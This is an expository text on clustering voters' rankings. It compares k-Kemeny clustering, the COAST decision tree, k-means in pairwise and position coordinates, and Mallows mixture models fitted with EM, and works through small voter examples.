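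For real data, Benedetti and colleagues used about 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with k from 5 to 25. The total settled after about ten rounds for every k. Larger values of k gave lower totals, but the improvement shrank gradually and no number of groups stood out. They interpret this to mean that tastes in sushi are spread out and don't form a few distinct groups.

Borda rankings are faster to compute than exact centres, but if the algorithm still assigns voters by Kendall distance, moving the centres to Borda rankings can raise the total distance. The proof that the algorithm stops then no longer applies, and in principle it could return to an earlier grouping and repeat the same steps. Benedetti and colleagues guarantee steady improvement and stopping only for exact centres.

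A simple fix is to adopt the Borda ranking as a group's new centre only if it lowers the group's total Kendall distance. The total then never rises, and the algorithm must stop. It may stop with a centre that isn't a Kemeny ranking, so if there are few enough candidates, an analyst could finish by computing a Kemeny ranking for each final group.

### Splitting voters with questions about pairs

COAST (consensus ranking distribution tree), the decision tree in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, doesn't compute centres until the groups are final. It splits the voters with a question such as "is A above B?", then splits each resulting group with another question.

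COAST chooses questions using the sum of p(1 − p) from the previous section, which is zero when everyone in a group agrees. For the nine voters, the sum is 1.48. Asking about A and B separates the camps and lowers the size-weighted average over the two groups to 0.22. Asking about C and D puts voters from both camps in each group and only lowers the average to 1.08. COAST therefore asks about A and B, or about another pair that separates the camps equally well.

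The algorithm stops dividing a group when its sum falls below a chosen threshold, or it can grow a large tree and then merge the groups whose separation helps least. It skips questions that earlier answers have settled. For instance, if a group puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C.

A faster version always uses the question about the pair of candidates on which the group is most evenly divided. With 150 candidates and eight groups, this reduced the running time from 18 minutes to 15 seconds. The two versions gave similar results in the experiments, but the shortcut ignores how the answers relate to the rest of the ballot. The nine voters split 5 to 4 on every pair, so the shortcut rates the question about A and B the same as the much worse one about C and D.

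In a test with 50 candidates and voters drawn from eight concentrated Mallows models, disagreement within groups levelled off once COAST had found the right number of groups. COAST also recovered four groups almost perfectly from noisier data with 20 candidates, even though some groups were more spread out than others.

The sushi data were harder to divide. The first question separated people by which of two kinds of sushi they preferred, and the tree in the paper ends in eight groups, each with 10 to 14 per cent of the people. The sum of p(1 − p) was still between 8.7 and 9.0 in every group, compared with 11.25 for random rankings, so two people from the same group would disagree on about 17 or 18 of the 45 pairs on average. The questions make the groups easy to describe, but the rankings within each group have little in common.

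COAST also never revises a split; later questions can only divide the groups further. If a voter in the first camp casts BACD, the question about A and B puts that voter in the DCBA camp, although BACD is five swaps from DCBA and only one from ABCD. An analyst can correct such mistakes by using the groups' Kemeny rankings as starting centres for the alternating algorithm, which would move this voter back to the ABCD camp in its first round.

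## What k-means does when it is given rankings

k-means is fast, and nearly every statistics package includes it. Rankings are also easy to write as lists of numbers, so an analyst could skip the search for Kemeny rankings and run k-means on the ballots directly. The result depends on which numbers represent a ballot. Position coordinates give each candidate's place, and pairwise coordinates have an entry of +1 or −1 for each pair of candidates. With the pairs in the order AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, the nine voters from the earlier sections look like this.

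| Voters | Ballot | Position coordinates | Pairwise coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ABCD | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | ABDC | (1, 2, 4, 3) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | DCBA | (4, 3, 2, 1) | (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |
| 1 | CDBA | (4, 3, 1, 2) | (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1) |

The next table shows the results of running k-means with k = 2 in both systems, from the same poor start as before, with both centres in the larger camp. The cost is the sum of squared straight-line distances from the voters to their centres.

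| Step | First group | Second group | Cost, positions | Cost, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign voters to ABCD and ABDC | 3 ABCD, 1 CDBA | 2 ABDC, 3 DCBA | 72 | 80 |
| Move the centres to the means | no change | no change | 35.1 | 39 |
| Reassign the voters | 3 ABCD, 2 ABDC | 3 DCBA, 1 CDBA | 23.1 | 31.1 |
| Move the centres to the means | no change | no change | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Both runs find the two camps. The groups are the same as with Kemeny rankings at every step, but the centres differ. After the first assignment, the Kemeny ranking of the first group is ABCD, while its mean lies a quarter of the way from ABCD to CDBA, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1) in pairwise coordinates.

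### Average positions

In position coordinates, the final centres are (1, 2, 3.4, 3.6) and (4, 3, 1.75, 1.25). Each entry is a candidate's average place on the group's ballots, so sorting the candidates by these numbers gives the group's Borda ranking, which is ABCD for the first group and DCBA for the second. On average, the first group places C only slightly ahead of D, which the ranking ABCD does not show.

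Viappiani's clustering method uses the same coordinates as k-means, but before reassigning voters it replaces each average with the ranking obtained by sorting the candidates by average position. k-means sorts only at the end, if at all. The two methods can therefore assign a voter differently. For example, a centre at (1, 2, 3.4, 3.6) is only slightly closer to ABCD than to ABDC, but sorting moves it to ABCD, which is farther from ABDC.

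Average positions contain less information than average pairwise coordinates. A candidate's place on a ballot is one more than the number of rivals above them, which gives

average position = (m + 1)/2 − half the sum of the candidate's margins over the rivals,

where a margin is the share of voters who prefer the candidate to the rival minus the share who prefer the rival. The formula doesn't work in reverse. If one voter each casts ABC, BCA and CAB, every candidate has an average position of 2. The same is true if one voter casts ABC and another casts CBA. The first group has a majority cycle in which every contest is 2 to 1, and the second is tied on every pair, but k-means in position coordinates gives both the centre (2, 2, 2).

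### Average margins

In pairwise coordinates, each entry of a centre is the margin for that pair. The first camp's centre is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2) because the camp is unanimous on five pairs and prefers C to D by 60 per cent to 40, a margin of 0.2.

A list of margins need not correspond to any ranking. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, four voters cast ABC, three cast BCA and two cast CAB. Their mean on the pairs AB, AC and BC is (0.33, −0.11, 0.56). The signs put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle.

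For three candidates, Zwicker describes the geometry with a cube whose axes are the three pairwise coordinates. Six of its eight corners are the rankings, and the other two, (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), are the two possible cycles. Every ballot is at one of the six ranking corners, but the mean can be anywhere between them, including close to a cycle. With more candidates, rankings occupy a smaller fraction of the corners. Four candidates have 24 rankings and 64 corners, while ten have 3.6 million rankings and about 35 trillion corners.

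K-means still works when there is a cycle, because it only has to measure distances to the centre. But an analyst who wants a ranking to represent the group would naturally choose the ranking whose corner is nearest the mean.

### The nearest ranking to the mean

That nearest corner is the group's Kemeny ranking. The proof takes two steps.

Two rankings v and r have entries that differ by 2 on each pair they order differently, and by 0 on every other pair. Squaring and adding these differences gives

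squared distance between v and r = 4 × Kendall distance between v and r.

The second step uses the formula for the mean from the first section, which also holds for lists of numbers. For a group of s voters with mean a, and any ranking r,

sum of squared distances to r = sum of squared distances to a + s × (squared distance from r to a).

The left-hand side is 4 times the total Kendall distance from the voters' rankings to r, and the first term on the right is the same for every r. The ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance is therefore the one closest to the mean.

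For the nine voters with the cycle, the sum of squared distances to the mean is 23.1. The table compares three rankings.

| Ranking | Squared distance to the mean | 23.1 + 9 × squared distance | Total Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1.88 | 40 | 10 |
| BCA | 2.77 | 48 | 12 |
| BAC | 3.21 | 52 | 13 |

Sibony, Jiao and Korba (2016), in *Controlling the distance to the Kemeny consensus without computing it*, credit the result to Jean-Pierre Barthélemy and Bernard Monjardet, who published it in 1981. Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin gave a related description in 2000 using plain distance, which adds up the differences without squaring them. Zwicker shows that both distances give the same nearest ranking to the mean. If a ranking's entry for a pair is r and the mean's entry is a, the plain difference is 1 − ra and the squared difference is 1 − 2ra + a². For a given mean, both totals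 are smallest for the ranking with the largest sum of ra. Zwicker concludes that the Kemeny rule, usually classed as a median method, is also a mean method.

The k-Kemeny problem is therefore k-means in pairwise coordinates with one extra rule, that every centre must be a ranking. The squaring in k-means is not what separates the two methods, since the squared distance between two rankings is just a multiple of their Kendall distance. They differ because k-means can put a centre between the corners of the cube. (Squaring the Kendall distance itself would be a real change, and *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies the average-like rule that results.)

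### From a mean to a ranking

The extra rule makes each round much more expensive. Computing the mean takes one pass through the ballots, but finding the nearest ranking is the NP-hard problem of finding a Kemeny ranking. Korba, Garcia and d'Alché-Buc (2018), in *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking*, write this step as an integer program. It has a variable equal to +1 or −1 for each pair, and it maximises the sum of each variable times the mean's entry for that pair. For every three candidates A, B and C, a constraint rules out cycles:

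−1 ≤ x(A, B) + x(B, C) + x(C, A) ≤ 1.

A cycle would make the three variables equal, so their sum would be 3 or −3. Position coordinates require no such constraints, because sorting any list of averages gives a ranking.

The same paper considers a third set of coordinates, the Lehmer code, which counts, for each candidate, how many alphabetically earlier candidates the voter ranks lower. ABC becomes (0, 0, 0), BCA becomes (0, 1, 1) and CAB becomes (0, 0, 2). Rounding each entry of an average code to the nearest whole number always gives the code of some ranking, so turning an average into a ranking is very fast. But distances between codes depend on the candidates' names, so swapping names can change the groups, which an election analyst would rarely accept. For example, BCA and CAB are both at Kendall distance 2 from ABC, but their squared distances from it are 2 and 4 in Lehmer coordinates.

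Another option is to use a quick ranking, such as the Borda ranking, and check how far it could be from the Kemeny ranking. Sibony and colleagues prove a bound that requires only the mean. Suppose θ is the angle between a ranking r and the mean, both seen as arrows from the centre of the cube. If θ is no more than 90 degrees, every Kemeny ranking is within

m(m − 1)/2 × sin²θ

disagreements of r. All rankings are equally far from the centre of the cube, so the one nearest the mean also has the smallest angle to it. The angle between r and a Kemeny ranking is therefore at most 2θ. A larger angle between two rankings means more disagreements, and an angle of 2θ corresponds to exactly the number in the formula.

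For the first camp's mean, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2), and the ranking ABCD, the bound is 0.63. Kendall distances are whole numbers, so a bound below 1 means that ABCD must be the only Kemeny ranking. The bound is much weaker for divided groups. For the 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, Sibony and colleagues could show only that the Kemeny ranking differs from the Borda ranking on at most 14 of the 45 pairs. Clustering should help, because the mean of a like-minded group lies closer to a corner.

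Converting a mean into a ranking also makes the Kemeny ranking unstable. In the earlier example with 51 ballots for ABCD and 49 for DCBA, if two voters change sides, every entry of the mean can move from 0.02 to −0.02. This small change reverses the Kemeny ranking. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, give an example with four candidates in which altering less than 5 per cent of the rankings can reverse more than half the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. They suggest allowing ties in the summary between candidates whom the group ranks almost equally. A k-means centre similarly represents near-ties with entries close to zero.

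### The cost of a divided group

The k-means cost measures how much the members of a group disagree with one another. Suppose a share p of a group of s voters prefers A to B. The mean's entry for this pair is 2p − 1. The voters who prefer A are 2(1 − p) away from it and the others are 2p away, so the pair adds

s × [p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p²] = 4s × p(1 − p).

Two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, disagree about the pair with probability 2p(1 − p). Adding up all pairs gives

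k-means cost of a group = 4 × s × half the average disagreement between two members.

Average disagreement here means the average Kendall distance over all such draws. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* uses the sum of p(1 − p) to choose the questions in its decision tree, so that tree and k-means in pairwise coordinates minimise the same quantity. However, the tree can separate voters only by their answers to questions about pairs.

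The same algebra gives the squared distance from one voter to a group's mean:

squared distance = 4 × (the voter's average disagreement with the members − half the members' average disagreement with each other).

Kernel k-means can cluster rankings using the Kendall distances between them, without writing out any coordinates. In *The Kendall and Mallows Kernels for Permutations*, Jiao and Vert use this method for rankings of many items. A sorting algorithm can find the Kendall distance between two rankings of 1,000 items in about 10,000 steps, even though there are 499,500 pairs of items to compare.

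The formula also shows a difference from k-Kemeny clustering. If a voter disagrees equally, on average, with the members of two groups, k-means assigns that voter to the group with more internal disagreement. This is because a divided group has a mean close to the middle of the cube, which is not very far from any ballot.

K-means can produce a group whose members have little in common except that they deviate from the main view. Suppose 20 voters rank ten candidates in the order ABCDEFGHIJ, and five others each swap two adjacent pairs in that ranking. The first swaps AB and CD, the second CD and EF, the third EF and GH, the fourth GH and IJ, and the fifth IJ and AB. With k = 2, the best k-means solution in pairwise coordinates puts these five in one group and the 20 in the other, with a total squared distance to the group means of 24. Three of the five agree with the main ranking on each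 disputed pair, so both groups have the same Kemeny ranking, ABCDEFGHIJ. The groups' means differ, with margins of 0.2 on the five disputed pairs in one group and 1 in the other, but reporting only the rankings would suggest that the clustering had found nothing.

In this example, the k-means groups have a total Kendall distance of 10, the same as when all the voters are in one group. The lowest k-Kemeny total is 8, which can be reached by using BADCEFGHIJ, the ranking of one of the five voters, as the second centre.

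### At most twice the k-Kemeny optimum

For rankings without ties, the total Kendall distance from voters to their groups' Kemeny rankings is between a quarter and a half of the k-means cost, however the voters are grouped. The grouping with the lowest k-means cost therefore has a total Kendall distance at most twice the minimum possible.

The lower limit holds because the sum of squared distances to a Kemeny ranking is 4 times its Kendall total, and no point has a smaller sum than the mean. The upper limit follows from the earlier argument about medoids. If a member's ballot is used as the centre, the Kendall total, averaged over all members, is s times the average disagreement between two members. This equals half the k-means objective, and a Kemeny ranking's total is no larger.

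Let C be the lowest value of the k-means objective. The best k-means groups have a Kendall total of at most C/2. The best k-Kemeny groups have a k-means objective of at least C, so their Kendall total is at least C/4. The Kendall total of the best k-means groups is therefore at most twice that of the best k-Kemeny groups.

The upper limit also holds if each group's centre is its medoid, since the best ballot does at least as well as the average one. An analyst who had the best k-means groups could therefore stay within the factor of two without computing any Kemeny rankings. But the alternating algorithm may not find those groups. If it finds groups with a k-means objective of 1.1C, the guaranteed factor becomes 2.2.

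### Seven voters on whom the methods disagree

Suppose three voters cast ABCD, three cast BADC and one casts DCAB. The two blocs disagree on the order of two pairs, AB and CD. The lone voter is at Kendall distance 5 from both blocs. There are only three ways to divide the three different ballots into two groups.

| First group | Second group | Total Kendall distance | k-means cost, pairs | k-means cost, positions |
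|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ABCD, 3 BADC | 1 DCAB | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 ABCD | 3 BADC, 1 DCAB | 5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 3 ABCD, 1 DCAB | 3 BADC | 5 | 15 | 13.5 |

k-Kemeny clustering separates the two blocs and lets the lone voter join either one. k-means combines the blocs and gives the lone voter a separate group.

The Kemeny method and k-means count a divided pair differently. If a voters in a group order the pair one way and b order it the other way, the Kemeny ranking disagrees with whichever side has fewer voters. The pair's contribution to the k-means sum of squared distances, divided by 4 to put it on the same scale, is ab/(a + b).

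| Division of the group on a pair | Kendall distance added | k-means cost added, divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

When the group divides evenly, a ranking must agree with three voters and disagree with the other three. The mean can be zero, halfway between the two sides, which halves the cost. When the group divides 3 to 1, the mean can move only part of the way towards the single voter, which reduces the cost by a quarter.

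Combining the blocs creates two pairs with a 3-to-3 division, which add 2 × 3 = 6 to the Kendall total but only 2 × 1.5 = 3 on the k-means scale. Putting the lone voter in a bloc creates five pairs with a 3-to-1 division, which add 5 × 1 = 5 to the Kendall total and 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 on the k-means scale. The combined group's mean is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), which places A and B level at the top and C and D level below them. No single ballot can express this, so the mean can't be used if the centre has to be a ranking.

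Position coordinates make k-means even more likely to isolate the lone voter. The lone voter's squared distance from each bloc is 18, which is 4.5 times the squared distance of 4 between the blocs. In Kendall distance the ratio is only 2.5. The ratio is higher for squared distance because it gives more weight to pairs such as A and D, who are three places apart in ABCD and in the opposite order on the lone ballot. Here, the lone voter is still isolated if the centres have to be rankings. With Borda rankings as centres, the squared distances total 12 if the lone voter is in a separate cluster and 18 if not.

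These comparisons are between the methods' best solutions. A single run of either method could end with either partition, because both partitions are stopping points for both alternating algorithms. The best solutions also differ only for some bloc sizes. With two voters in each bloc, both methods isolate the lone voter. With five in each, k-Kemeny clustering and k-means in pairwise coordinates both separate the blocs. With four, the two partitions tie under k-means.

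Rankings can disagree more when there are more candidates. Suppose one bloc of voters casts ABCDEFGHIJ, another bloc of the same size casts BADCEFGHIJ, and a lone voter casts JIHGFEDCAB. The blocs' rankings are at Kendall distance 2 from each other, and the lone voter's is at distance 44 from both. If each bloc has between 23 and 42 voters, k-Kemeny clustering into two groups separates the blocs, while k-means in pairwise coordinates isolates the lone voter. With 42 voters in each bloc, the k-means groups have a Kendall total of 84, about 1.9 times the optimum of 44. Similar examples with more candidates bring this ratio as close to 2 as desired, so the factor of two can't be improved.

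Neither answer is wrong, but the two blocs summarize the main divisions among the seven voters better than a group of one does. The k-means solution is more useful for finding unusual ballots, or for finding candidates whom most voters rank almost equally.

### Truncated ballots

Truncated ballots have zeros in their pairwise coordinates, one for each tied pair, and squaring then does change the distance. On a strong disagreement, where two ballots order a pair in opposite ways, the entries differ by 2, which squares to 4. On a weak disagreement, where only one ballot has a tie, they differ by 1, which squares to 1. The squared distance is therefore

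4 × (strong disagreements + 1/4 × weak disagreements).

The standard extension of Kendall distance, K(1/2), gives a weak disagreement a weight of 1/2, whereas k-means gives it 1/4. The ballots (A, B, C) and (A, E) from the earlier example have two strong and four weak disagreements, so they are 4 apart under K(1/2). Their squared distance in k-means is 12, which corresponds to 3 on the same scale.

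The weight on weak disagreements can affect the groups only if some centre is not a complete ranking. When all the centres are complete, a truncated ballot has one weak disagreement with each centre for every pair it leaves tied. Changing the weight then changes the ballot's distance to every centre by the same amount, so its nearest centre and the Kemeny ranking of each group stay the same.

The weight of a weak disagreement does matter if a centre can be a truncated ballot, as in Duchin and Tapp's clustering with medoids. Suppose one centre is BACD and the other is a ballot that ranks only A. A voter who casts ABCD has one strong disagreement with BACD and three weak ones with the short ballot. Under K(1/2) the distances are 1 and 1.5, so the voter joins BACD. With the weight of 1/4 that squaring gives, they are 1 and 0.75, so the voter joins the short ballot. Squaring therefore makes short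 ballots more attractive as centres.

Truncated ballots can also weaken the factor-of-2 guarantee. If the centres can be any valid ballots, complete or truncated, the same argument gives a factor of 4 under K(1/2), because the two weights can make the distances differ by up to a factor of 2.

If the centres must be complete rankings, the factor of two still holds. Each tied pair on a ballot then adds 1/2 to the Kendall total, whichever group the voter is in. Let W be the number of tied pairs across all ballots, and S the number of strong disagreements in the best k-Kemeny solution, whose total is S + W/2. The groups in that solution have a k-means cost of at most 4S + W, so the best k-means groups do too. Using each member's ballot in turn as its group's centre, with ties broken at random, shows that the number of strong disagreements with the Kemeny rankings of the k-means groups is at most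 half their k-means cost, and so at most 2S + W/2. Adding W/2 for the tied pairs gives at most 2S + W, which is twice the optimum.

In an average, a zero can also have two meanings. If everyone in a group ranks only A, the mean is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). If half the group casts ABCD and half casts ADCB, the mean is the same. The first group expresses no preference between B, C and D, while the second is evenly divided over them. Korba and colleagues interpret a zero for a missing comparison as a probability of 1/2 for each order, which treats these two cases alike. An analyst can distinguish them by also reporting how many voters ranked each pair.

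Position coordinates require a position for every candidate, including those a voter left unranked. Viappiani describes a convention for voters who have ranked only some of the candidates and might prefer an unranked candidate to a ranked one. If a voter ranks l of the m candidates, the candidate in place r gets the expected position r(m + 1)/(l + 1), and each unranked candidate gets (m + 1)/2. On the ballot (A, D) with four candidates, A gets 1.67, D gets 3.33, and B and C get 2.5 each, so D counts as worse than B and C even though the voter left them out. This convention suits surveys that ask about a random selection of items, but not elections in which leaving a candidate out means ranking them below the rest. The averaged convention fits those elections better, since it gives A and D positions 1 and 2, and B and C 3.5 each.

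### The differences side by side

The table compares the three methods for a group of s voters.

| | k-Kemeny | k-means, pairwise coordinates | k-means, position coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Rankings | One entry of +1 or −1 for each pair of candidates | One position for each candidate |
| Distance | Kendall distance | Squared distance, equal to 4 × Kendall distance between rankings | Squared distance, with more weight on pairs far apart in the ranking |
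| Centre | A ranking | A list of margins, which may contain a cycle | A list of average positions; sorting it gives the Borda ranking |
| Cost of finding a centre | NP-hard, but practical with few candidates | About s × m(m − 1)/2 additions | About s × m additions |
| Uniqueness of a group's centre | Several rankings can tie | Always unique, though several rankings can be equally near it | Always unique, though candidates can tie when sorted |
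| Ties on truncated ballots | A weak disagreement usually counts 1/2 | A weak disagreement counts 1/4 | Depends on the positions given to unranked candidates |
| How the result reads | An order of the candidates that a voter could have cast | How many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate | How high the group places each candidate on average |

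## Mallows mixtures: clusters as probability distributions

The ranking BDAC disagrees with ABCD on three pairs of candidates and with DCBA on the other three. If ABCD and DCBA are the centres, k-Kemeny clustering has to put a BDAC voter wholly in one group, and only the tie-breaking rule determines which. A mixture model represents this uncertainty by treating each group as a probability distribution over rankings and giving every voter a probability of belonging to each group.

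### The Mallows model

The usual distribution for a group is the Mallows model, which has a central ranking and a spread parameter φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ballot is

P = φᵈ / Z,

where d is the ballot's Kendall distance from the central ranking. Each extra disagreement therefore multiplies the probability by φ. The constant Z makes the probabilities of all m! rankings add up to 1. Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, write it as a product:

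Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m − 1)).

The product comes from building a ballot one candidate at a time, in the order of the central ranking. A new candidate added at the bottom creates no disagreements, and one placed higher creates one disagreement for each candidate below it. The third candidate can be placed above zero, one or two others, which gives the factor 1 + φ + φ².

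The same procedure generates random ballots. With centre ABCD and φ = 1/2, B goes below A with probability 2/3, C then goes last of the three with probability 4/7, and D goes last of the four with probability 8/15. The probability of generating ABCD is the product of these, 20.3 per cent.

| Distance from ABCD | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rankings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
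| Probability of each | 20.3% | 10.2% | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The central ranking is the most common ballot, but four out of five voters in this group cast a different one. When φ is close to 0, nearly everyone casts the central ranking, and when φ = 1, all 24 rankings are equally likely.

For n independent ballots with total distance T from the centre, the probability of the whole profile is φᵀ / Zⁿ. Z is the same for every central ranking because relabelling the candidates changes no distances. The most likely centre is therefore again the ranking with the smallest T, the Kemeny ranking. The most likely φ makes the model's expected distance from the centre equal to the ballots' average distance, T/n.

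The nine voters from the earlier sections (three ABCD, two ABDC, three DCBA and one CDBA) have the Kemeny ranking ABDC, with T = 24. Their average distance from it is 2.67, which gives φ = 0.86. Random rankings would average 3, so under a single Mallows model the voters' rankings look nearly random, even though the voters form two sharply opposed camps.

### Mixing several groups

A Mallows mixture has k groups, each with its own share of the electorate, centre and spread parameter. A voter comes from group g with probability w, the group's share, and then casts a ballot from that group's Mallows model. The probability of a ballot is therefore

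P = the sum, over all groups, of w × φᵈ / Z,

with each group's own w, φ, d and Z. The probability that a voter belongs to a particular group is that group's term divided by the sum.

Take the ABDC voters, who are at distance 1 from ABCD and 5 from DCBA. If the groups have equal shares and both have φ = 1/2, then w and Z cancel, and the probability of belonging to the nearer group is

(1/2)¹ / [(1/2)¹ + (1/2)⁵] = 16/17,

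or about 94 per cent. In this case only the difference between the two distances matters, and each extra disagreement doubles the odds. The BDAC voter, at distance 3 from both centres, has a probability of 1/2 for each group.

### The EM algorithm

This calculation requires the shares, centres and spreads, which are unknown at the start. The standard way to estimate them is expectation–maximisation (EM), which resembles the alternating algorithm:

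1. Choose starting values for the shares, centres and spreads.
2. Expectation step: compute each voter's probability of belonging to each group.
3. Maximisation step: divide each voter among the groups in these proportions and re-estimate the groups. A group's share is the average of the voters' membership probabilities. Its centre is the Kemeny ranking of the ballots, weighted by membership. Its φ is the value that matches the weighted average distance from the new centre.
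4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change.

Suppose EM starts on the nine voters with centres ABCD and DCBA, equal shares and φ = 1/2 for both groups.

| Voters | Distances from the centres | Probability of the ABCD group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ABCD | 0 and 6 | 64/65 |
| 2 ABDC | 1 and 5 | 16/17 |
| 3 DCBA | 6 and 0 | 1/65 |
| 1 CDBA | 5 and 1 | 1/17 |

The memberships in the ABCD group add up to 4.94 voters, so its share becomes 55 per cent. Both centres stay the same, because the weighted majorities still agree with them on every pair. The weighted average distances are 0.50 and 0.45, whereas a Mallows model with φ = 1/2 has an average of 1.64, so the spread parameters fall to about 0.16 and 0.14. Each disagreement now lowers a ranking's probability more, and the ABDC voters' probability of belonging to the ABCD group rises from 94 to more than 99.9 per cent. Further rounds bring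 the shares close to 5/9 and 4/9, and the spreads to about 0.13 and 0.08. EM has found the same groups as k-Kemeny clustering, and the ABCD group's larger spread means that its voters agree with one another slightly less.

No round of EM can make the profile less probable, but like the alternating algorithm, EM can stop at a local optimum. Lu and Boutilier reduce this risk by starting from the result of the alternating algorithm with Kendall distance and Kemeny centres. The maximisation step also requires finding Kemeny rankings, which is difficult, so they replace the exact search with a quicker one. It starts from the old centre and moves each candidate above the one ahead of it as long as a majority of the group prefers the candidate being moved.

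### k-Kemeny clustering as a special case

Suppose all groups have equal shares and the same φ, and every voter belongs entirely to one group. If T is the voters' total distance from their groups' centres, the joint probability of the ballots and the grouping is

φᵀ / (kZ)ⁿ.

For any φ below 1, the likelihood is largest when T is smallest. The k-Kemeny partition minimizes T by definition, so it is also the most likely partition.

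k-means has the same relation to mixtures of Gaussian distributions, the familiar bell curves. If every group has the same share and the same variance σ² in all directions, the density of a point x in a group with centre c is proportional to exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²). Multiplying over all points puts the sum of squared distances in the exponent, so the likeliest all-or-nothing partition is the one with the lowest k-means cost.

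In pairwise coordinates, the squared distance between two rankings is 4 times their Kendall distance d. A Gaussian centred on a ranking therefore gives other rankings densities proportional to φᵈ, with φ = exp(−2/σ²). Restricting that Gaussian to rankings and normalizing it gives a Mallows model.

As φ approaches 0, EM's membership probabilities approach 0 or 1 (except for ties), and each group's distribution concentrates on its central ranking. The mixture then becomes a list of rankings, each with its share of the voters, like the compressed electorates in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*.

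When groups overlap, assigning each voter to a single group makes the groups look tighter than they are. For example, if two equal groups rank three candidates, with centres ABC and CBA and φ = 1/2, about 24 per cent of voters cast a ballot closer to the other group's centre. Assigning everyone to the nearest centre puts these voters in the wrong group and reduces the average distance to the centre from 0.90 to 0.57. Estimating φ from the resulting clusters gives about 0.30 instead of 0.5, even with unlimited ballots. EM avoids this bias by counting such voters partly in each group.

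### Groups with different shares and spreads

A voter whose ranking is equally far from two groups' centres is more likely to belong to the larger group. With φ = 1/2, each additional disagreement with a centre halves a ranking's probability, so if one group is eight times as large as another, a voter with three fewer disagreements with the smaller group's centre is equally likely to belong to either.

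Unequal spreads can change the assignment more. The table shows two groups of equal size with centres ABCD and DCBA, first with the same spread and then with a tight ABCD group and a loose DCBA group.

| Ballot | Distances | Probability of ABCD group, φ = 0.5 and 0.5 | Probability of ABCD group, φ = 0.1 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 and 6 | 98% | 99% |
| BACD | 1 and 5 | 94% | 87% |
| BADC | 2 and 4 | 80% | 28% |
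| BDAC | 3 and 3 | 50% | 2% |

BADC is two swaps from ABCD and four from DCBA, yet in the last column it probably belongs to the DCBA group. This is because members of the tight ABCD group rarely differ from ABCD by two swaps, while members of the loose DCBA group often differ from DCBA by four. k-means in pairwise coordinates has a similar bias towards divided groups, but k-Kemeny clustering does not.

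A mixture may not give a small camp its own group, even though each group has its own share and spread. In the earlier example with 100 ABCD voters, 100 ABDC voters and one DCBA voter, two groups centred on ABCD and ABDC make the ballots over 10⁵⁰ times more probable than one group for the 200 and another for the dissenter. A single Mallows group fits the 200 badly because it can't give half its probability to each of two neighbouring rankings. The mixture therefore splits the 200, as k-Kemeny clustering does.

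### From complete rankings to single comparisons

*Mixtures of distance-based models for ranking data* (Murphy and Martin, 2003) presented one of the first methods for fitting these mixtures. According to Lu and Boutilier, the method required complete rankings, and its running time grew with m!, the number of possible rankings of m items. *Cluster Analysis of Heterogeneous Rank Data* (Busse, Orbanz and Buhmann, 2007) presented a single model for ballots of different lengths, with an EM algorithm fast enough for practical use.

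One way to handle a truncated ballot is to assume that the voter has a complete ranking and has revealed only the top of it. The ballot's probability is then the sum over all complete rankings that begin the same way. If u candidates are unranked and the ballot has S strong disagreements with the centre (pairs that the two order in opposite ways), the sum is

φˢ × Z(u) / Z(m),

where Z(u) is the constant for u candidates. The ballot (A, D) has two strong disagreements with ABCD and three with DCBA. With equal shares and φ = 1/2, it belongs to the ABCD group with probability 2/3. When the groups have the same φ, the Z terms cancel and the tied pairs have no effect on membership.

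Lu and Boutilier allow any set of pairwise comparisons, even a single statement that a voter prefers A to C. Computing the exact probability of such data is extremely hard in general. When φ = 1, it amounts to counting the complete rankings that fit the comparisons, and no fast way to do this is known. Lu and Boutilier therefore sample complete rankings for each voter and run EM on the samples.

Their sampler inserts candidates one at a time, as above, but allows only positions that fit the voter's comparisons. The resulting probabilities are approximate. For example, with centre ABC, φ = 1/2 and a voter who prefers A to C, it produces ABC, ACB and BAC with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, but the correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The sampler is exact for truncated ballots, and a slower version corrects the error in other cases by rejecting some proposed rankings. Both versions assume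 that which pairs a voter reveals does not depend on the voter's preferences, which Lu and Boutilier acknowledge is not always realistic.

EM returns one best estimate of each centre, with no measure of its uncertainty. *Probabilistic Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2018) takes a Bayesian approach, which gives a probability to every possible combination of centres, spreads and memberships. The earlier five-voter calculation of how likely each ranking was to be the correct one is a small example of this approach, with one group and a known spread.

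With more candidates there are too many rankings to list, so the method takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes moving one candidate a few places in a group's centre, and is more likely to accept the move if the new centre is closer to the group's ballots. The share of steps at which A is above B estimates the probability that the group's centre ranks A above B. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) extends the approach to an unknown number of groups.

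Vitelli and colleagues also allow other distances, including the footrule and the squared distance between positions, but Z has no simple formula for these two. It can be computed from the number of rankings at each distance, but published counts stop at 50 candidates for the footrule and 14 for the squared distance. For more candidates, they estimate Z by random sampling.

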